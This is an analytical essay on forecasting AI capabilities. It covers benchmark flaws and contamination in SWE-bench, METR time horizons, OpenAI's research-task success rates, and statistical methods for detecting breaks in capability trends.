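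The formula also predicted that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with a simple one. The first date looks about right. The best score was still 80.9% in late February 2026, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that collects reported scores, lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos, which METR had tested by May. The second date was much too late, since Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in Vals AI's minimal scaffold by 1 September 2026. Models reached expert-level performance on RE-Bench about a year before the forecast date of December 2026. That was inside the 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which was too wide to help a planner much.

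### What moves a score besides ability

The effect of a scaffold varies from model to model, so a forecaster can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models did better in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with a bare command line, by between 4% (GPT-5.4) and 25% (GPT-5). A more elaborate scaffold can also lower scores. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex.

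Changes in the testing setup can look like progress. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly when it retested key models. Fitting a trend across that date without correcting for the upgrade would overstate the gain in ability.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* excluded a reported 71.7% for the reasoning model o3 on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts. If a model solves a task one time in five, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 67% of the time. But a working engineer would have to identify the correct attempt without the benchmark's hidden tests.

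Models also differ in what their developers train them to do well. Ho and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from a single ability estimate for each model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A forecast for the best score on a coding benchmark may therefore depend on which company is ahead.

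### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified gives the model a description of a real software bug and the code that contains it. Hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems audited. In one problem, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

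That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, and their 87% forecast and 90% milestone are both above 84%. Other forecasts for this benchmark were also too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

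A model can pass a flawed problem if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for such contamination, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software.

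Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the engineers judged flawed. Either the flaws were less serious than the engineers thought, or the model knew or guessed what the tests required, but the scores alone can't show which. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%, and doubted that flaws explained why scores stood near 80% at the end of 2025.

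In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agent would score 87% on a benchmark of fixing real bugs. A year later, scores on that benchmark partly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The forecast could therefore be right about the score but wrong about the ability to fix bugs, or the reverse.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these tasks reject correct fixes and others accept incomplete ones, so it isn't clear whether the scores are too high or too low.

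### Turning ability into task length

A scale built from many benchmarks depends less on flaws in any one of them. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, then fitted a formula that converts it into METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 on this scale, which predicts a time horizon of 181 minutes. This is between METR's original measurement of 138 minutes and its revised measurement of 214. The best models gain 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the predicted horizon by about 7.6. Most single benchmarks predict the horizon less well than the combined scale, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

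Ho and colleagues extend the trend for three years and forecast an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, with a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They seem to count 168 hours in a week. With weeks of that length, I can reproduce both ends of the range by starting from GPT-5 and adding three years of gains at 0.45 or 0.67 units per year, the ends of their interval for the yearly gain. The same calculation with the central rate of 0.55 gives about 8 weeks instead of 17. In 40-hour working weeks, this recalculated forecast would be 33 weeks, with a range of 11 to 125.

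The reconstruction also indicates that the interval covers uncertainty about the growth rate but not about the conversion formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted to horizons of a few hours at most and here apply to more than 1,000 hours. They call the forecast naive and say it could fail if growth in compute slows or if AI systems speed up AI research. When they repeated the exercise with data up to September 2024, the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date as a hard test because reasoning models appeared right after it.

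The new forecast can already be checked against GPT-6 Astra. If the formula's three hours at GPT-5's release in August 2025 grow 7.6-fold a year, they reach about 27 hours by September 2026. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is about one and a half times as long, which is a modest miss given that METR changed its tasks in between.

### Few models have both records

To predict a model's time horizon from its training compute, forecasters need models for which both are known. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for such models among 62 AI systems, using public records up to 12 August 2026.

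| Public record | Closed models (27) | Open-weight models (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

Which values are missing depends on what companies disclose and which models METR tests, so a forecaster can't treat the gaps as random. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate. A curve fitted to the seven complete cases would therefore describe models older than the ones whose successors people most want to forecast.

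The capability records also depend heavily on one organisation, METR, whose time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's data. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in one is likely to recur in the others. Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original and revised tasks. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Switching to the revised tasks would therefore shorten a doubling time of seven months to less than six, with no change in the models. Seven models is a small sample, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the scale would take about 31 models.

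The audit is a single-author preprint with a hand-picked sample, so seven in 62 is not an estimate for all AI models. Costa proposes, among other things, retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. This could link the old and new scales, and measuring those models' time horizons would fill the empty cells in the table's last column. Neither step would reveal how much compute went into closed frontier models, for which release date remains the most widely available input.

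## Adjusting for features of the task in real research work

Real research work is often messier, harder to check and less tolerant of failure than test tasks, so a forecast based on test results needs adjusting before it applies. The size of the adjustment depends on whether the gap between tests and real work stays constant or grows.

A constant gap between test and real tasks acts like an error in the starting level and delays the forecast by a fixed time. If models can handle real tasks only a tenth as long as the test tasks they can handle, and both lengths double every four months, the delay is about 13 months. If the length models can handle grows more slowly for real tasks than for test tasks, the delay keeps increasing, and a fixed adjustment can't correct the forecast.

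### METR's messiness scores

METR looked for both effects in its 2025 study. Kwa and colleagues listed ways in which their tasks were easier than real work. Software scored every task, which excluded most open-ended ones. Models had nobody to cooperate or compete with, they rarely had to ration a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruined the task. The researchers drew up 16 "messiness" factors from such differences and scored the longer tasks on them.

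Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half, which suggests that the gap is constant. Kwa and colleagues designed these checks to detect large differences in trend, and they say progress could still be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

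METR also tested models on a small set of real changes to its own code, and the result depended on whose time was used to measure task length. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as expected from their time horizons when task length was measured by the contractors' time. A one-hour horizon would then correspond to tasks that take a maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes, a gap of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of 9 to 17 months.

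### Witkin's objections to the tasks and timings

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR should have headlined the result for the messier half of its tasks, because those are the most realistic. No model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of them. That is a fair warning about how capable models were in early 2025, but it isn't a time horizon, because a success rate depends on how long the tasks are. It also doesn't contradict the finding that both halves improved at a similar rate.

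Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training. METR took 46 task families from HCAST, its main source of longer tasks, and Witkin matched 35 of them to the original list. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. METR later re-estimated the horizons without the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell sharply, but those of most other models changed only slightly, which partly addresses the concern.

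Witkin's most serious objection concerns the human timings. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts, got about three successful timings per task, and paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly. The bonuses he describes weaken this last point, because the fastest person on a task received extra pay equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time. On a task that averages four hours, at $75 an hour, working an hour longer earns $75, while being fastest earns $300. The extra hour therefore pays only if it lowers the chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. But someone with no hope of being fastest still had a reason to work slowly.

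Because of these problems, every horizon could be too high or too low. Slow work would make the tasks look too long, whereas unusually skilled recruits would make them look too short. The doubling time is affected only if the error differs between short and long tasks. This is hard to check because METR estimated the human times for most of the longest tasks instead of measuring them.

### Reliability and the cost of checking

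When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, many people took the result as a sign that AI had outgrown the test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He was right about 80%, where METR put the model's horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes.

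Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software work, where programs can check the results. METR found far shorter horizons for visual computer use, which supports his point.

The reliability a task requires depends largely on how hard the result is to check. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a person three hours, and the person then checks the result. If the agent succeeds, the person saves three hours minus the checking time. If it fails, they lose the checking time and do the task themselves. On average, using the agent saves time when

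success rate > checking time / task time

If checking takes 15 minutes, the agent must succeed more than 8% of the time. The threshold rises to 50% if checking takes an hour and a half, and to 80% if it takes 2 hours 24 minutes. The rule assumes that the person notices every failure. Where undetected mistakes can do damage, the required success rate is higher.

A 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable guide for work like fixing a bug when an existing test can confirm the fix, but a poor one for work like choosing a research direction, where checking the choice may take months.

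### Work that requires judgement

Lee notes that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well. METR included some work of this kind in its November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

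There is also a structural reason to expect slower progress on such work. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check each attempt, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found in those two fields may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

This prior is difficult to turn into a numerical adjustment. If no model produces a useful design, there is no rate of improvement to extrapolate. METR's messiness scores don't help much either, because even the messiest tasks in that study had automatic scoring.

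### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

AI companies can measure how well agents do on tasks closer to real work, because their researchers give agents thousands of requests. OpenAI first published success rates for such requests in September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Over the previous six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

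OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for agents working on their own, so it is a better comparison with METR's tests.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages combine very different kinds of work. Three of the rates in the table come from OpenAI's update. The other two, for technical questions and environments, come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

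| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

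Ease of checking doesn't explain this order. Software can test code more easily than it can judge a status report, yet agents did much better at communication than at code for serving models. The tasks may differ in length, and a classifier may accept a mediocre report more readily than a broken program. TechRadar also mentions that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

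OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half of the requests are for monitoring and half are for serving code, the success rates in the table give an average of 52%. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the requests, the average rises to 65.5% even if the agents haven't improved. In its September post, OpenAI noted particularly large increases in technical help and monitoring between January and August, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could have held the average down.

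The September figures also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If a fifth of the tasks were left out and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The omitted tasks probably include much of the work that is hardest to check.

Agents that fail more than half the time are evidently still useful. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October. People still mostly chose what to work on. The Russian article reports that researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas with an agent.

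### How the growth rate depends on the success rate

OpenAI's two task lengths are enough to fit a rough version of METR's logistic curve. If we place each group at its geometric midpoint, 2.83 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.66 hours for the longer, we have two data points for each month. We can then solve for the two unknowns, h and β, in the formula for the odds of success, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

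In March the odds were 0.299 for the shorter tasks and 0.149 for the longer ones. The odds halve when the length doubles, so β is 1.0 and the 50% horizon h is 2.83 × 0.299, or about 0.84 hours. In October the odds were 0.852 and 0.538. They fall by only 37% when the length doubles, so β is 0.66 and h is 2.2 hours. The general formula for horizons gives the other rows.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
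|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 0.84 hours | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 90% | 5.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | none, the horizon fell |

The same four percentages therefore support both a claim of very fast progress and a claim of almost none, because the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks but only 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. This made the curve shallower, so extending it towards very short tasks shows little improvement there.

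The 30% and 50% rows are fairly close to the data, but the last two rows describe tasks much shorter than any in the two groups and are very sensitive to small errors. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would barely change, at 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time would drop from 19 months to about six.

OpenAI's curves also cover shorter tasks, so they offer a partial check. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, adjusts OpenAI's success rates upwards and estimates an 80% success horizon of 16 minutes for October. The unadjusted curve must therefore cross 80% at less than 16 minutes, which supports the low estimate and suggests that agents fail on short tasks more often than the two-point fit predicts. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend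 implies.

A mixture of easy and hard kinds of work could produce such a shallow curve. If agents completed every short monitoring task but only half of the short coding tasks, and researchers requested equal numbers of each, the average success rate on short tasks would be 75%. The combined curve would therefore never reach 80% and would have no 80% horizon, even though agents were completely reliable at monitoring. A forecast of when agents can take over one kind of work should use the success rates for that kind.

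METR's series has shown a similar split between success rates, at least for a while. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, according to figures in The Decoder. Extending the 80% trend from those two models would have predicted almost no progress, but by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly seven times GPT-5's original figure on both measures. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, but it is a reason not to extend OpenAI's seven months of slow growth at the 80% success rate very far.

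### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam compares these real-work horizons with the horizons predicted from benchmarks. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons at 80% success and finds that the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's real-work horizon. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for its own work with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from that chart, and the predicted horizon is 41 times as long.

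Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, multiplied by 16 and 9 minutes respectively, imply benchmark figures of 8.8 and 6.2 hours. Both are predicted from an index rather than measured. GPT-6 Astra's working-week horizon instead implies 3.6 to 8 hours for OpenAI, which gives a gap of 14- to 30-fold, smaller than Naam's 33-fold but still large.

Naam adjusted OpenAI's success rates because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes break. At least one person had completed each of METR's original tasks, so none of them were impossible. The adjustment assumes that Naam estimated the share of such failures correctly. In the two-point calculation, if one request in ten were impossible, dividing both October rates by 0.9 and refitting the curve would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If one in five were impossible, the horizon would be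 44 minutes, and the gap to 8.8 hours would shrink to a factor of 12. Naam says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The adjustment may also remove too many failures. A forecast for real research should count failures to work out what an ambiguous request means, because that is part of a researcher's job. It can leave out failures caused by impossible requests or broken tools, since a person would fail in those cases too.

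The larger uncertainty is whose time OpenAI's estimates represent. METR's task lengths are based on people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's are closer to the time its own researchers would need, the contractor experiment suggests that the same task would be five to eighteen times longer on METR's scale. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam acknowledges this difference and cites estimates of up to tenfold, which would leave a factor of 3.3 to be explained by messiness and other factors. The adjustment is based on a small set of changes to one organisation's code, so it is hard to say how much of the gap it explains at OpenAI.

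The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At a 50% success rate, the figure for GPT-6 Astra is 40 hours, compared with 2.2 hours in OpenAI's October data, an 18-fold gap. Unfamiliarity with the code could explain the whole gap, but only if its effect is at the very top of METR's range.

### From a gap to a date

If the gap stays at 33-fold, adjusting for it adds log2(33), or five doublings, to the forecast, which takes about 20 months at one doubling every four months. Google's 41-fold gap adds only another month. Even a hundredfold gap would add little more than two years in total, so a large constant gap is compatible with rapid automation of research.

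Naam argues that the gap is growing instead, and the two-point calculation supports this for March to October. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown 3.4-fold in those seven months, while OpenAI's 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, so the gap would have widened by a factor of about 2.6. At those rates, it would widen another fivefold in the following year.

The difference greatly affects forecasts, such as when agents will complete eight-hour research tasks at OpenAI 80% of the time. Reaching that length from 16 minutes in October 2026 requires 4.9 doublings.

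| Assumption | Doubling time | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap to a benchmark trend | 4 months | June 2028 |
| 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon did | 5 months | November 2028 |
| 80% horizon keeps its own rate since March | 19 months | mid-2034 |

The last date depends on the least reliable number in the calculation, the October success rate on the longer tasks. If that rate were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would start higher and grow faster, and the same method would give November 2028, more than five years earlier. A change in the mix of requests could easily produce a difference of three percentage points.

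## The speed-up of 2024 and how a break is detected

Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four and a forecaster doesn't notice. Over the next twelve months the horizon grows eightfold instead of 3.3-fold, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.4. Restarting the forecast from the newest model corrects the level, but if the forecaster keeps the old slope, the next twelve-month forecast will again be too low by a factor of about 2.4.

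Something close to this seems to have happened in 2024. The most thorough check is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, in which Epoch AI compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to.

### Eight curves and four measures

Two of the four measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with the same kind of formula as the ECI, but applied it to individual questions. One uses mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of an American competition, and the other uses WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

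Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Score y at time t | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a single break | A change at a date found by search |
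| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A slope that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | An infinite score at date t0 |

For METR's measure, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and every faster curve is superexponential. Epoch AI constrained the last five curves not to bend downward. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown.

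The backtest uses an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it had used all the data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cut-off, because a shorter period would hardly test forecasting and a longer one would leave too few cases.

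Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases of three companies, and two converted the records into daily values. The main conclusions held in all four.

On three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Separating reasoning models from non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models.

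The ranking was close, though. Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and checked whether another curve would have ranked first. Several accelerating curves did well enough that they can't be ruled out. The data therefore support faster growth than before, but don't show whether the new rate is constant or still rising.

The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Nobody listing candidate curves in June 2024 would have included a split between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until that September. A backtest keeps later scores out of the fitting procedure, but people who have seen those scores still choose which curves to test.

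On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under that benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, and the first forecast in the backtest dates from January 2025, after the supposed break, so the backtest could easily have missed a real change of slope.

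The three positive results also overlap, since they cover many of the same models and some of the mathematics tests in the third measure are also used in the ECI. All three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, so they provide little evidence about work that is harder to check.

### Testing a known date and searching for an unknown one

The easiest break to test is one with a date fixed in advance. An analyst who suspects that a new training method changed the trend on a certain day can fit a straight line to all the data, then a line that may bend on that day. The bent line always fits at least as well, so the test has to show that it fits better by more than chance would explain. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, credit the standard test for a known date to Chow (1960). It uses the ratio

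F = (error removed / extra parameters) / (error remaining / (data points − parameters))

where the errors are sums of squared distances from the line.

Epoch AI's earlier study, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted a straight line and a bent one to 17 record-setting ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Its published statistics imply that the bend reduced the squared error by about 42%. If the date of the bend had been fixed in advance, the bent line would have three parameters, one more than the straight line, and F would be 0.42 / (0.58/14), or about 10. If the errors were independent, a value that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

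That percentage doesn't apply here, because Epoch AI searched for the date. It tried 5,000 candidates and kept the one with the smallest error, 8 April 2024. The more dates are tried, the more likely it is that one fits well by chance. If an analyst tests ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so 5,000 candidates amount to far fewer than 5,000 separate tests, but the threshold for F must still be higher than for a date chosen in advance.

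*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1995) extended this kind of search to several breaks. For every possible set of break dates, the method fits each stretch of data separately and adds up the squared errors. It then chooses the set with the smallest total. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break doesn't improve the fit enough.

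Epoch AI used a simpler guard against detecting a false break. It compared the curves on two scores, AIC and BIC, which penalise a curve for each parameter and are better when lower. With the break date counted as a parameter, the bent line scored 43.6 on AIC against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC against 50.4. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is fairly good evidence, though counting a search over 5,000 dates as one ordinary parameter is probably too lenient. The comparison also left out smooth exponential growth, which the 2026 study later included.

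A straight line can fit the data well even when the slope has changed a lot. In the same statistics, the straight line explained about 94% of the variation in the scores and the bent line explained 97%. An analyst who checked only the straight line's fit would have missed a near-doubling of the pace.

Ho and colleagues measured how often a search for a break finds an acceleration that didn't happen. They simulated AI models improving at a constant rate, searched for the best break date, and reported an acceleration whenever the slope after that date exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. When the rate of progress did double, the search usually found the change within two to three months under moderate noise.

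An alarm from such a search is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled, and the search always detects a real doubling but raises a false alarm 38% of the time when there is none. After an alarm, the chance of a real doubling is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which people then investigate by other means.

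The risk could be greater in real data. If AI progress follows Farmer and Lafond's random walk, one unusually good model raises every later point, and a few of them in a row look just like a steeper slope.

### How large the break was, and when it came

Several analyses of the ECI or its predecessor give roughly the same size for the speed-up. The table converts Ho and colleagues' units into ECI points, using the models that fix the ECI scale.

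| Analysis | Break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data since 2023 | April 2024 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, longer record | mid-2024 | not given | not given | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | by type of model | 6 | 14 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI's headline figure for the third row is a speed-up of about 90%. Its 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to a tripling. The same study found a smaller speed-up of 40% on METR's time horizon, in October 2024.

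Missing the break would have led to a large forecasting error. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 127 on 9 April 2024. Adding the old trend of 8.3 points a year from there gives 141 for 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out with a score of 154. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, this 13-point gap means the forecast time horizon would have been too short by a factor of about six.

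Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning models came out. That timing is puzzling if those models caused the speed-up.

The shape of the fitted line may be part of the answer. Epoch AI's earlier study required the two pieces to meet at the break, so the line could bend but not jump. Its newer analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, fits reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. A search that allows no jump will tend to place the bend between that meeting point and the real jump, which is where the earlier study placed it.

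But the non-reasoning models had sped up too. In the same data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year for these models therefore combines a year of almost no growth with a year of fast growth. About 6 of the 11 points came by late September 2024, so the faster growth began well before developers could have learned much from the public success of reasoning models.

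This contrast depends heavily on GPT-4, whose score has an interval from 121 to 130. If its true ability was near the bottom of that range, most of the flat year disappears. I would date the break only to sometime in 2024.

Since then, growth has looked steady. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to 13 record-setting models, reaches 170 at the end of 2026. The 90% range for a new record-setting model at that point is 166 to 176. Cotra's January forecast was 169.

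### Which data to keep after a break

Forecasters who believe that a break has happened have to decide how much of the earlier data to keep. Bai and Perron suggest that using only data from after the latest break may give better forecasts, while Pesaran and Timmermann show that it can be better to keep some of the older data. Older data bias the estimated slope towards its former value, but there may be so few new data points that a slope estimated from them alone is mostly noise.

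The random walk makes the trade-off easy to calculate. K is again the typical size of a year's random shock. For a window that covers both sides of the break,

expected squared slope error = (share of old data × change in slope)² + K² / (length of window in years)

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the slope changes by 0.89 a year. The table gives the typical factor by which the slope error alone makes a forecast twelve months ahead wrong. It assumes five years of data from before the break and a K of 0.5, so chance typically moves the horizon by a factor of 1.6 in a year.

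| Time since the break | All data | New data only | Best window | Old data in the best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5 months |
| 6 months | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3 months |
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 months |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 months |

Three months after the break, a forecaster who ignored it would do slightly better than one who used only the new data. By six months, the one who used only the new data would do better. The best share of old data is K² divided by twice the squared change in slope times the years since the break, as long as the result is below one. The best window is therefore longer when the data are noisier. With a K of 0.92, the value suggested by Farmer and Lafond's line, the best window one year after the break would include about 14 months of old data.

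Pesaran and Timmermann reach the same conclusions for a broader class of regressions. Data from before the break help more when the break is small, when it is recent, and when those data are less noisy than the data after it.

In practice, nobody knows the date or size of the break, and both have to be estimated from the same short record. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, using such estimates to calculate the best mix of old and new data usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data. Averaging forecasts from many different windows, without estimating the break date, worked best when the effect of a predictor changed by a small amount, but estimating the date first was better when the change was large. Choosing the window by backtest also worked well in many cases. The simulated series had 100 or 200 observations, many more than any record of the best AI models.

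METR's three windows from January 2026 gave forecasts of 14, 24 and 48 hours for September. Their geometric mean is 25 hours, while the reported figure was a working week, or about 40 hours. Averaging the forecasts would have been more accurate than using the long window alone, but less accurate than using the short one.

Pesaran and Timmermann advise having at least two to three observations per parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so a line fitted only to reasoning models needs four to six models. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, the fourth came out in April 2025 and the sixth in August 2025, seven and eleven months after the first. In the example with doubling times of seven and four months, if a forecaster waited that long to change the slope, the forecast would already be too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3.

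### Explaining a break and predicting it

Forecasters wouldn't have to wait for enough data if they could predict a break from its causes. Epoch AI lists three changes that happened over the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning late in training and let models use more computation while answering, and models began to write out their reasoning. All three are plausible causes, but the changes came too close together for forecasters to separate their effects using the trend.

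A plausible cause for a bend in a trend is also easy to find once the bend is known. In the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, participants compare several explanations with the record. One explanation, training on human ratings of answers, was rejected because it didn't fit the record. One participant connects growth in useful training data with the chance of completing each part of a long task, then concedes that this is "all kind of annoying retrodiction". Retrodiction means deriving a result that is already known, which is a much easier test of an explanation than forecasting.

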